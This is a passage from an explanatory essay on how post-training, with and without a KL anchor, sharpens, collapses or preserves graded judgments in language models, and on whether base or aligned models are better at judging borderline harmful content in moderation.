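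The tuned network still used the detail to some extent. When Li and colleagues examined its ordinary next-token predictions instead of its decisions, the predictions' response to a change in the detail was 0.56 of the original. One network can therefore use a distinction in one kind of output and barely use it in another. Mistral's sentence probabilities and numbered choices diverged similarly, although in that case tuning improved the choices.

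A distinction that a probe can find may still be hard to use. Li and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear readout on a task that depended on the distinction. The readout took 154 to 244 training steps to reach 95% of the attainable reward on the base model, and 233 to 432 after anchored training. After supervised tuning, it did not reach that level within 2,000 steps. The information had shrunk to such a small share of the variance that ordinary training was slow to pick it up. The probes avoid this problem by rescaling the activations first, so they measure what a network contains, not how easily a developer could use it.

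### One token per class without an anchor

When the researchers removed the anchor, the networks in the main world settled on one token for each class, regardless of the detail. The researchers had predicted sharpening, in which training amplifies the token that the base model already preferred on each stream. This would happen if each stream had its own parameters, and the networks did sharpen at first. But streams share parameters in a real network, so a push toward A on some streams also raises A on the others, and this common push took over before the reward stopped improving.

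In the sharpening formula for the choice between a class's two tokens, the slope k first rose slightly above 1, then ended at 0.43 with GRPO. A shift b of at least 4.6 favoured one token by about 100 to 1 on streams where the base model had been evenly split. The log-odds still varied a little with the detail, but this variation would almost never show up in samples. The favoured token matched the base model's average preference in only five of nine combinations of model and class.

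Results were also unusually uniform in the main world, where all 48 unanchored runs in a repeat of the experiment collapsed. In two other worlds, the outcome ranged from sharpening to partial collapse, depending mostly on the pretrained network.

The anchor prevented the collapse only above a minimum strength, which for GRPO was somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02. Li and colleagues point out that most current recipes for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards leave the anchor out.

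### When erasure happens

None of these runs erased the detail. To find out what would, the researchers trained for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000 and added heavy weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's parameters unless training pushes them back. After supervised tuning, the invisible part kept 0.69 of its original decodability at 10,000 steps and 0.30 at 30,000, but only 0.001 at the end. The visible part stayed at 0.90.

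With an anchor of β = 0.04, the same treatment left 0.64 of the invisible part and nearly all of the visible part. Weight decay therefore erased only what neither the reward nor the anchor required. This was a deliberate stress test, so it shows that erasure is possible but not that it is common. Linear probes may also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so the network may contain more than these figures suggest.

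### Checks on open language models

Li and colleagues also compared the released base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. The models read streams from hidden processes they had never seen, and the researchers tested how well probes could recover what a perfect predictor would infer. Post-training changed the best R² by at most 0.05 for the full inference and, apart from three exceptions in the smallest model, by at most 0.06 for the invisible part. But in the later half of the networks, the activations' effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions they use) fell by 12% to 19%. Someone who measured only rank could have concluded that these models had lost information.

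In a second experiment, the researchers used GRPO to train two of the base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on a text version of the main world. This version had six letters, two per class, and the reward again depended only on the class. Without an anchor, the models sharpened instead of collapsing as the small networks had. The slope of their preferences between equally rewarded letters rose to between 10 and 20. At a slope of 15, a preference of 0.6 becomes 0.998.

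Anchored training returned the slope to about 1, but the time this took depended on β. With β of at least 0.3, the slope was between 1.00 and 1.08 after 1,000 steps. With β = 0.04, it first rose to between 6 and 9, and in the one run that the researchers continued, it took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return to about 1. At this lower β, a developer who stopped at 1,000 steps would have a strongly sharpened model despite the anchor. The detail remained fully decodable in every run, with or without the anchor.

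The study comes closest to graded judgment in a real base model here, because it measures the slope directly in a matched comparison. But the letters have no meaning, and the slope describes a choice between two correct answers. Li and colleagues note that nobody has measured the size of these effects in post-training on natural tasks.

### From letters to categories

Suppose a reward depends only on whether an item belongs to a category, so that "yes" is correct for both chairs and bookends as furniture. The reward then ignores how clearly each item belongs, a distinction like the ignored detail in the artificial world. By analogy, we might expect post-training to leave this distinction decodable even if the answers stop reflecting it.

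The analogy is imperfect because the detail was independent of the class, whereas a model can hardly classify an item without some information about how close it is to the line. Degree therefore seems more likely to remain represented. One of the other worlds is closer to this case, because a model there needs the detail to keep track of the class. In that world, supervised tuning still cut the detail's use to 0.35 or less, while the transformers retained at least 0.91 of its decodability.

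The anchor's protection is also limited. Li and colleagues derive from the formula for the RLHF optimum that two answers with the same expected reward keep the log-odds the starting model gave them. This could apply to "yes, clearly" and "yes, just about". If both earn the same reward, and the starting model splits 20 to 80 between them for bookends, the anchored optimum keeps that ratio. Their relative frequency would still mark bookends as borderline.

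"Yes" and "no" earn different rewards, so the protection doesn't cover the odds between them, and the reward changes those odds. A second result from the paper is that if each answer has the same expected reward for two items, training changes the log-odds between the answers by the same amount for both items.

If the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.25, training adds 4 to the log-odds of "yes" for every item above the line and subtracts 4 for every item below it.

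| Side of the line | Yes-probability before | Yes-probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Under | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Under | 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Over | 0.55 | 0.985 |
| Over | 0.95 | 0.999 |

The items stay in the same order, and the two items over the line stay the same distance apart in log-odds. But the items at 0.45 and 0.55, which were close together, end up almost as far apart as a clear member and a clear nonmember. No single pair of values for k and b in the sharpening formula would produce this step at the line.

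The step depends on the reward being the same for all items on one side of the line. If the reward is instead 1 whenever the answer matches a randomly chosen rater, the gap between the expected rewards for "yes" and "no" is smaller for items that people disagree about. For the tomato, where 60% say "yes", the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Starting from an even split with β = 0.25, the probability of "yes" would rise to 0.69 for the tomato, compared with 0.98 for an item on which everyone says "yes". With a fixed line, both would rise to 0.98. A reward that reflects disagreement can therefore preserve some of the gradation in the answers themselves.

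### Why a temperature may not restore it

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that an RLHF model's probabilities on factual multiple-choice questions were badly calibrated, but that adjusting the temperature fixed much of the problem. This makes the loss of gradation look easy to repair. Changing the temperature can undo sharpening but not collapse, so RLHF seems to have mostly sharpened the probabilities on those questions.

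Calibration on factual questions compares a model's confidence with how often the model is right, whereas graded membership concerns how many people apply a word. A temperature that makes 0.7 match 70% accuracy on an exam won't necessarily make 0.7 match 70% of people saying yes for a category. It might come close if RLHF had stretched both kinds of log-odds equally, but that would need testing against how often people apply the word.

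Adjusting the temperature also can't remove a step. In the example with the fixed line, training widened the gap between the items at 0.45 and 0.55 from 0.4 to 8.4 in log-odds, but left the gap between the items at 0.55 and 0.95 at 2.7. A temperature of 21 would restore the first gap but shrink the second to 0.13, so the clear case at 0.95 would look almost the same as the borderline one at 0.55.

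### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Li and colleagues trained their networks with a reward that contained no disagreement. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) varied how strongly training pushed a model and how much the preference labels agreed. They used 2,953 questions about everyday choices with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The questions cover six cultural values, including individualism and attitudes to uncertainty. For each value, they trained separate copies of a model toward each side and tested them on new questions.

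The paper compares each model with itself before and after further training. The starting models were GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. The paper calls all three starting checkpoints base models, but GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant.

The main outcome is the share of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the trained side's answer without an instruction to take either side. Dierking and colleagues call a concentration on one side "default collapse". A large shift could also produce this concentration, so default collapse is not evidence that order was lost.

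For RLHF on Llama-3.1, the researchers gave each training question one preference label and reversed the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the questions. The table gives the anchor's strength, while the paper's β is the inverse of that strength, so the largest β values mean the weakest anchor. The starting model's share is 50% when averaged over training toward both sides.

| Anchor strength | All labels favour the trained side | 75% do | 55% do |
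|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 58% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 93% | 70% |

With a weak anchor, a 75% majority had the same effect as unanimity, because the reward models gave the majority's side the higher score on nearly every question, including most of those whose labels the researchers had reversed. With a 55% majority, the reward models favoured the majority's side on about two thirds of questions, which is close to the 70% in the table. The trained model may have given whichever answer had the higher score, however small the difference.

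Those differences were much smaller than a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model would produce. For a 75% majority, the median gap between the answers was 0.03 to 0.26, compared with 1.10 for a perfect fit. For a 55% majority, it was at most 0.01, compared with 0.20. The gaps were probably so small because each reward model had only six or seven training steps. But the gap is divided by the anchor strength, so at a strength of 0.001 even a gap of 0.01 changes the log-odds by 10 at the optimum, enough to make the favoured answer nearly certain.

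The experiment can't show whether a reward model would learn which items are borderline. The labels to reverse were chosen at random, so no question was more disputed than another. Real raters disagree more about bookends than about chairs, and a reward model could learn a smaller gap for bookends with enough examples.

The verdict counts are also somewhat unreliable. After RLHF, the models put an average of only 13% to 41% of their probability on the two answer letters, depending on the setting, and each setting had only one training run per value and side.

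### Recovering the other side

Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models could still take the side that training had opposed. They described one side and told the model to answer from it, then did the same for the other side. Before training, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on 88% of questions. After supervised tuning on labels from one side only, it followed both on 0.9%. Its ability to recognise which answer expressed which side fell from 76% to 11%.

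Two further results suggest that much of the knowledge remained after training. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked the trained models to reply in their own words, the models still leaned toward the requested side, which they had almost never chosen from a list. An AI judge gave these replies an average of 5.12, down from 6.28 before training, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the instruction.

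The researchers then briefly trained the models to recognise both sides' answers. This restored instruction-following to 95% on new questions, though the models still defaulted to the trained side on 90% of them. The recognition prompts resembled the instruction prompts, so some of the recovery may be new learning rather than renewed access to old knowledge. The free-text replies are better evidence because they came before this training.

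Both results concern opposing values, and a model could take either side on request without having a graded view of its own. The equivalent test for graded categories would be to ask a tuned model how many people in 100 would call a tomato a fruit, and check whether its estimates match how often people apply the word, even though its yes-or-no answers no longer do.

### Belief stability in matched pairs

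Controlled experiments isolate one of the many training signals that go into a released model. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) compared 12 released models with their base versions, using probes to estimate which statements each model represents as true. Some of the tuned models, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, also had preference training.

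The study measures how stable a belief is when it is combined with other statements. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but the Oslo belief is more fragile if the model also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. To score a belief P, the researchers put it after each other statement x that the model doesn't reject, in the form "Given x, P". Stability is the share of these combinations in which the probe's probability that P is true stays above a threshold.

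The 12 pairs were each compared on three kinds of statement (city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions), giving 36 comparisons. Among statements that both versions treated as true, the tuned model had the higher average stability in 28 comparisons, or 77.8%. The size of the difference varied widely, and in some of the other eight comparisons the base model was clearly more stable.

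This result would fit sharpening inside the network, because beliefs with probabilities near 1 have further to fall before they cross a threshold. But Dies and colleagues did not match the base and tuned models on the strength of each belief, so we can't tell whether tuning made beliefs stronger, less dependent on context, or both. The threshold also differs between models. It is the lowest probability of any statement that the probe classes as a belief, so a single weak belief can lower it and make all the others look more stable.

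The absolute scores also depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. When the researchers used another method, tuned models' scores clustered near 1, but the ranking of beliefs within each model stayed similar. Comparing the average stability of two models is therefore less reliable than comparing the stability of two beliefs in the same model.

Statements about word definitions, such as "Decalogue is an astronomer", come closest to category judgments. However, the researchers labelled every statement true, false or neither, and the "neither" statements contain invented words such as "dostab", so they are not borderline cases.

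## Should a base or an aligned model judge what is harmful?

Since post-training can make a model's answers more extreme, a developer who wants graded judgments of harm might go back to the base model. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. People apply "harmful" by degree, so some messages are borderline.
2. A base model learned the word from human text, so its probabilities reflect how people apply it.
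3. Post-training distorts those probabilities.
4. The base model is therefore the better guide to borderline cases.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the distortion outweighs whatever post-training improves.

### Degrees of harm and kinds of harm

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that "harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. It is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things. It is vague because, even if we settle on emotional harm, it is unclear how upsetting a message must be to count. People who disagree about whether a message is harmful may therefore disagree about the kind of harm or the degree.

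A yes-probability can't separate how people interpret "harmful" from how they judge a message under each interpretation. Suppose a message mocks somebody's appearance, and 70% of readers who think of emotional harm call it harmful, while none of those who think of physical harm do. If the two groups are equally large, the application rate, or the share of all readers who call the message harmful, is 0.35. A base model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.35 would match that rate, but a moderator whose policy covers emotional harm needs the 0.70.

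Clearer instructions can remove some of the disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies and, for one task, rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coders were the researchers themselves and had labelled the same texts before, so the gain may be smaller for other people. Plenty of disagreement remains at 0.64, so the premise that people apply such words by degree seems safe, as long as we don't treat every disagreement as a matter of degree.

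### How well base models predict people's answers

A base model learns what people write, which differs from how they would judge. People rarely write that a pancake recipe is harmless, and they mostly use the word "harmful" when warning about something or disputing a warning. The word's frequency in text is therefore a poor measure of how often people would apply it to a given item if asked.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) tested 45 models on how well they predict the spread of people's answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions come from 20 datasets, including DICES, which concerns the safety of chatbot conversations. A score of 100 means a model's probabilities match people's answers exactly, and 0 means they are no closer than an even split over the options. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, so its probabilities were only a little better than an even split.

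Base models can be prompted to answer with an option letter. When the prompts were designed so that the next token would be one of these letters, even a base model with half a billion parameters gave them up to 0.98 of its probability. However, a model that gives the same answer to every question, as some base models did on the insurance claims, would also put high probability on the letters.

### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

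Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Among larger models, the tuned version usually did better overall. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. Tuning added up to 40 points on questions with a strong consensus, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94. It reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split. For a yes-or-no question, that is a split of about 76 to 24. On questions that divided people more evenly, the base models did better.

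This is the best evidence for preferring a base model on borderline cases. The researchers compared matched models, but they used token probabilities for the base models and asked the tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models did better that way. Using token probabilities for both would probably have made tuning look worse.

A more serious problem is that a flat answer scores well whenever people are divided. Suppose people split 50–50 on one question and 90–10 on another. Under the SimBench formula, a model that always answers 50% scores 100 on the first question and −100 on the second. A model that is always certain, and picks the majority answer on the second question, scores −150 on the first and 50 on the second. Going from the flat model to the certain one produces the same pattern Hu and colleagues found, although neither model's confidence depends on how divided people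 are. The base models score above 0, so they are not completely flat, but some of their advantage on divided questions may come from flatness alone.

Hu and colleagues estimate that the tuned models lost 1.74 points on average because their answers were narrower, but gained 6.46 from the other effects of tuning, which probably include better instruction-following.

Another matched comparison found a larger effect, this time on how varied a model's answers are. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) collected ten answers to each of 200 questions from each of the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B, and grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. The base model's answers to a question fell into 9.3 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.6. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1% of questions before tuning and 28.5% after. This method can put two phrasings of the same opinion in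 different groups, so tuning may have reduced variety in judgment much less than variety in wording.

The argument now supports only the narrow claim that a base model's probabilities tend to be closer to people's judgments than an aligned model's on questions that divide people fairly evenly. That is of limited use to a moderator, who doesn't know in advance which messages will divide people.

### The argument for a firm answer

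A moderator has to leave a message up or take it down, and an assistant has to answer a request or decline it. Rules often set a cutoff where there is no natural boundary. A speed limit of 50 km/h doesn't imply that 49 is safe and 51 dangerous, and a moderation policy can likewise put its cutoff inside the grey zone. The people who wrote the policy are responsible for where the cutoff falls, and the model only has to apply it. An aligned model suits this job because it has been trained to follow instructions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one reading to be useful, and object only when doing so causes one of the losses they describe.

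A service can treat identical messages alike without sharpening the model's probabilities, by removing every message with a yes-probability above 0.5. If it instead drew each verdict at random, two identical messages with a yes-probability of 0.6 would get different verdicts 48% of the time. Firmer judgments would make random verdicts more consistent, and so fairer, but the better reason to choose an aligned model is that it can apply a written definition.

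### What a bare verdict leaves out

The label "harmful" by itself doesn't distinguish a mild insult from a death threat, or a clear case from a disputed one. Severity and agreement can vary separately, since everyone might agree that an insult is slightly harmful but be evenly divided over a post that some consider very dangerous. A severity rating would separate the insult from the threat, and an estimate of how many people would say "harmful" would separate clear cases from disputed ones. A service that has time to review only 500 of its 10,000 flagged messages needs both to decide which ones its staff should read.

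Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the disappearance of the grey zone a "loss of residuals". In 2023, after a new law prohibited school library books depicting "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider the Bible a classic borderline case under that rule. A "yes" or "no" doesn't show that the case is borderline, and the librarian may need a short explanation of why it is difficult.

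A verdict is also hard to appeal if nobody can say who made the underlying choice. A judge who decides what a word means gives reasons, and other courts can reject them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model makes the same kind of choice without a recognisable procedure, then presents the result as if it followed from the rule. Their example is Constitutional AI. They discuss a study by He and colleagues in which several models applied Anthropic's principles and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity. The study's proposed remedy is to tighten the rules until the disagreement goes away. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflects real differences between reasonable positions, and that full agreement among the models could be worse because it would hide those differences.

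Their paper offers a taxonomy with examples but does not measure how often these losses occur. It also does not support base models in particular. A yes-probability of 0.6 comes with no reasons and doesn't show whether the doubt is about emotional or physical harm. An aligned model can describe both readings if asked, so it is the better choice for appeal and explanation.

### Whether models are uncertain about the right cases

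Uncertainty is useful for triage only if it is higher on the messages that people dispute. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models label 100 texts from each of their 14 tasks. They measured disagreement among the models on a scale from 0 (all give the same label) to 0.5 (evenly split). In the seven tasks where people agreed more, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 on texts that the three coders labelled alike and 0.250 on texts they labelled differently. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Small changes to the prompt also changed most models' labels more often on the disputed texts.

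Disagreement between models is therefore a usable but weak warning sign. A value of 0.25 corresponds to roughly 11 of the 13 models giving the same label, so a service that used only two or three models would miss many disputed texts.

Model judges are less accurate where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. On yes-or-no labels, a model judge scored 0.93 where all five agreed, but 0.755 where the leading label had only a plurality.

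*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Five models and three people rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| What they rated | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
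| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

The models came close to people on task quality, which has checkable requirements. On the two criteria that the researchers class as subjective, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but apparently on a standard that people only partly shared. If so, agreement among models would be weak evidence that a case is clear.

The two sets of results may differ because Nakamura and colleagues gave everyone detailed written rules. If so, models should judge harmfulness more reliably when a policy defines "harmful" than when the word is left undefined. Neither study tested this on safety judgments, and neither included a base model in the sense used here. Mukherjee and colleagues call some of their judges "base", but these are released models used off the shelf.

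### Practical ways to keep borderline cases visible

Asking an aligned model for a graded answer has the most support. GPT-4's typicality ratings preserved much of people's ordering. Ni and colleagues tested whether graded answers also capture disagreement, using hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They asked models what share of people would apply a label, and compared this with sampling ten verdicts. In 95% of 120 comparisons, the stated share was better at identifying the items that people disagreed about. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority's label, so the best method depends on whether the goal is to find disagreement or to predict the majority's label.

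The stated shares were still poor on the most divided items, where the minority was between a third and a half of people. Their average error across models was 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the task and on whether the models reasoned first. Always answering 50% would have given an error of at most 0.17. A stated share can therefore help to find disputed messages, but it shouldn't replace polling people about those messages.

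In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on tasks whose answers vary from person to person. The prompts included earlier answers as examples. The tuned model was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On a survey of values, Gemma's accuracy barely changed after tuning, from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average logarithmic loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This suggests that the tuned version was much more confident in its wrong answers. On ordinary tests of ability, tuning rarely reduced accuracy.

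These comparisons are matched, and they suit the base model because the examples show it what kind of answer to give. But many of the tasks involve predicting one person's answers rather than estimating an application rate, and the overall counts don't separate judgments of harm from other judgments. Examples have mixed effects on aligned models. In Ni and colleagues' tests, adding five examples brought the stated shares closer to the human shares in 80% of comparisons on hate speech but in none on helpfulness.

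Sorensen and colleagues also trained the base models on samples of varied human answers, using ordinary supervised learning. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, the trained models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Post-training can therefore teach a model how answers vary, which gives developers an option besides an untouched base model or a standard aligned one.

Recalibration can undo sharpening, but it requires a sample of messages for which the share of people who apply the label is known. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) proposes calibration methods for the related problem of labeling emotions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that rescaling one trained judge's scores never helped as much as putting human-rated examples in its prompt. With thousands of messages, each labeled by several people, a developer could instead train a small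 model to predict these shares directly. In Ni and colleagues' hate speech test, such a model's predicted disagreement correlated with people's actual disagreement at 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. But on the most divided posts, the small model's error was 0.26, higher than the best large model's 0.17.

Averaging over phrasings cancels some of a model's answering habits, and the spread between phrasings can flag a disputed case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a proposal by Dave Willner in which a model applies several paraphrases of a policy to each message. If the verdicts conflict, the message goes to the people who write the policy. The prompt-sensitivity results of Nakamura and colleagues make this proposal plausible, but they did not test the full procedure. Averaging can't remove an error common to every phrasing. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same kind of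 limit when averaging over models. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation with people's ratings rose from about 0.25 with one model to 0.38 with five, still below the 0.43 that a single person reached.

An explicit middle label is the easiest option to use but has the least direct support. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions. Encouragingly, they were less certain on questions that divided the human annotators. But for most models, the most common mismatch was choosing the middle label where an individual annotator had picked a side. That may be reasonable if the annotators were split, but evasive if they agreed. Like Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label, the middle label also doesn't rank the cases within it.

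On this evidence, I would keep using an aligned model for moderation rather than replace it with a base model. I would give the aligned model a written policy, ask it to rate each message's severity and estimate the share of people who would call it "harmful", and then apply the service's own cutoff. I would also run a base model with worked examples to check disputed messages.

### When each model learns from the last one's labels

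Developers often train new models on labels from older ones, so a small exaggeration could build up. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a related process "interpretive lock-in", in which one model's interpretation of a term enters a dataset and later users treat it as the truth.

The table is an illustrative calculation, not a finding. It assumes that the first model learns from people's application rates, each later model learns from its predecessor's yes-probabilities, and every round of training sharpens these values with a slope of 1.5.

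| People's application rate | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A slope of 1.5 would be easy to overlook in any one model, but three rounds multiply to a slope of about 3.4. A message that 60% of people call harmful is then scored as if 80% did. Small shifts can also add up. If each round also lowered the log-odds by 0.3, the same message would end at 49%, below the 50% line.

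Fresh human judgments would limit the drift. If they supplied half of the labels in every round, the message would reach 0.70 after three rounds instead of 0.80, and would eventually settle near 0.75. Supervised training on soft labels needn't sharpen judgments, so the slope could be 1, in which case the drift wouldn't build up.
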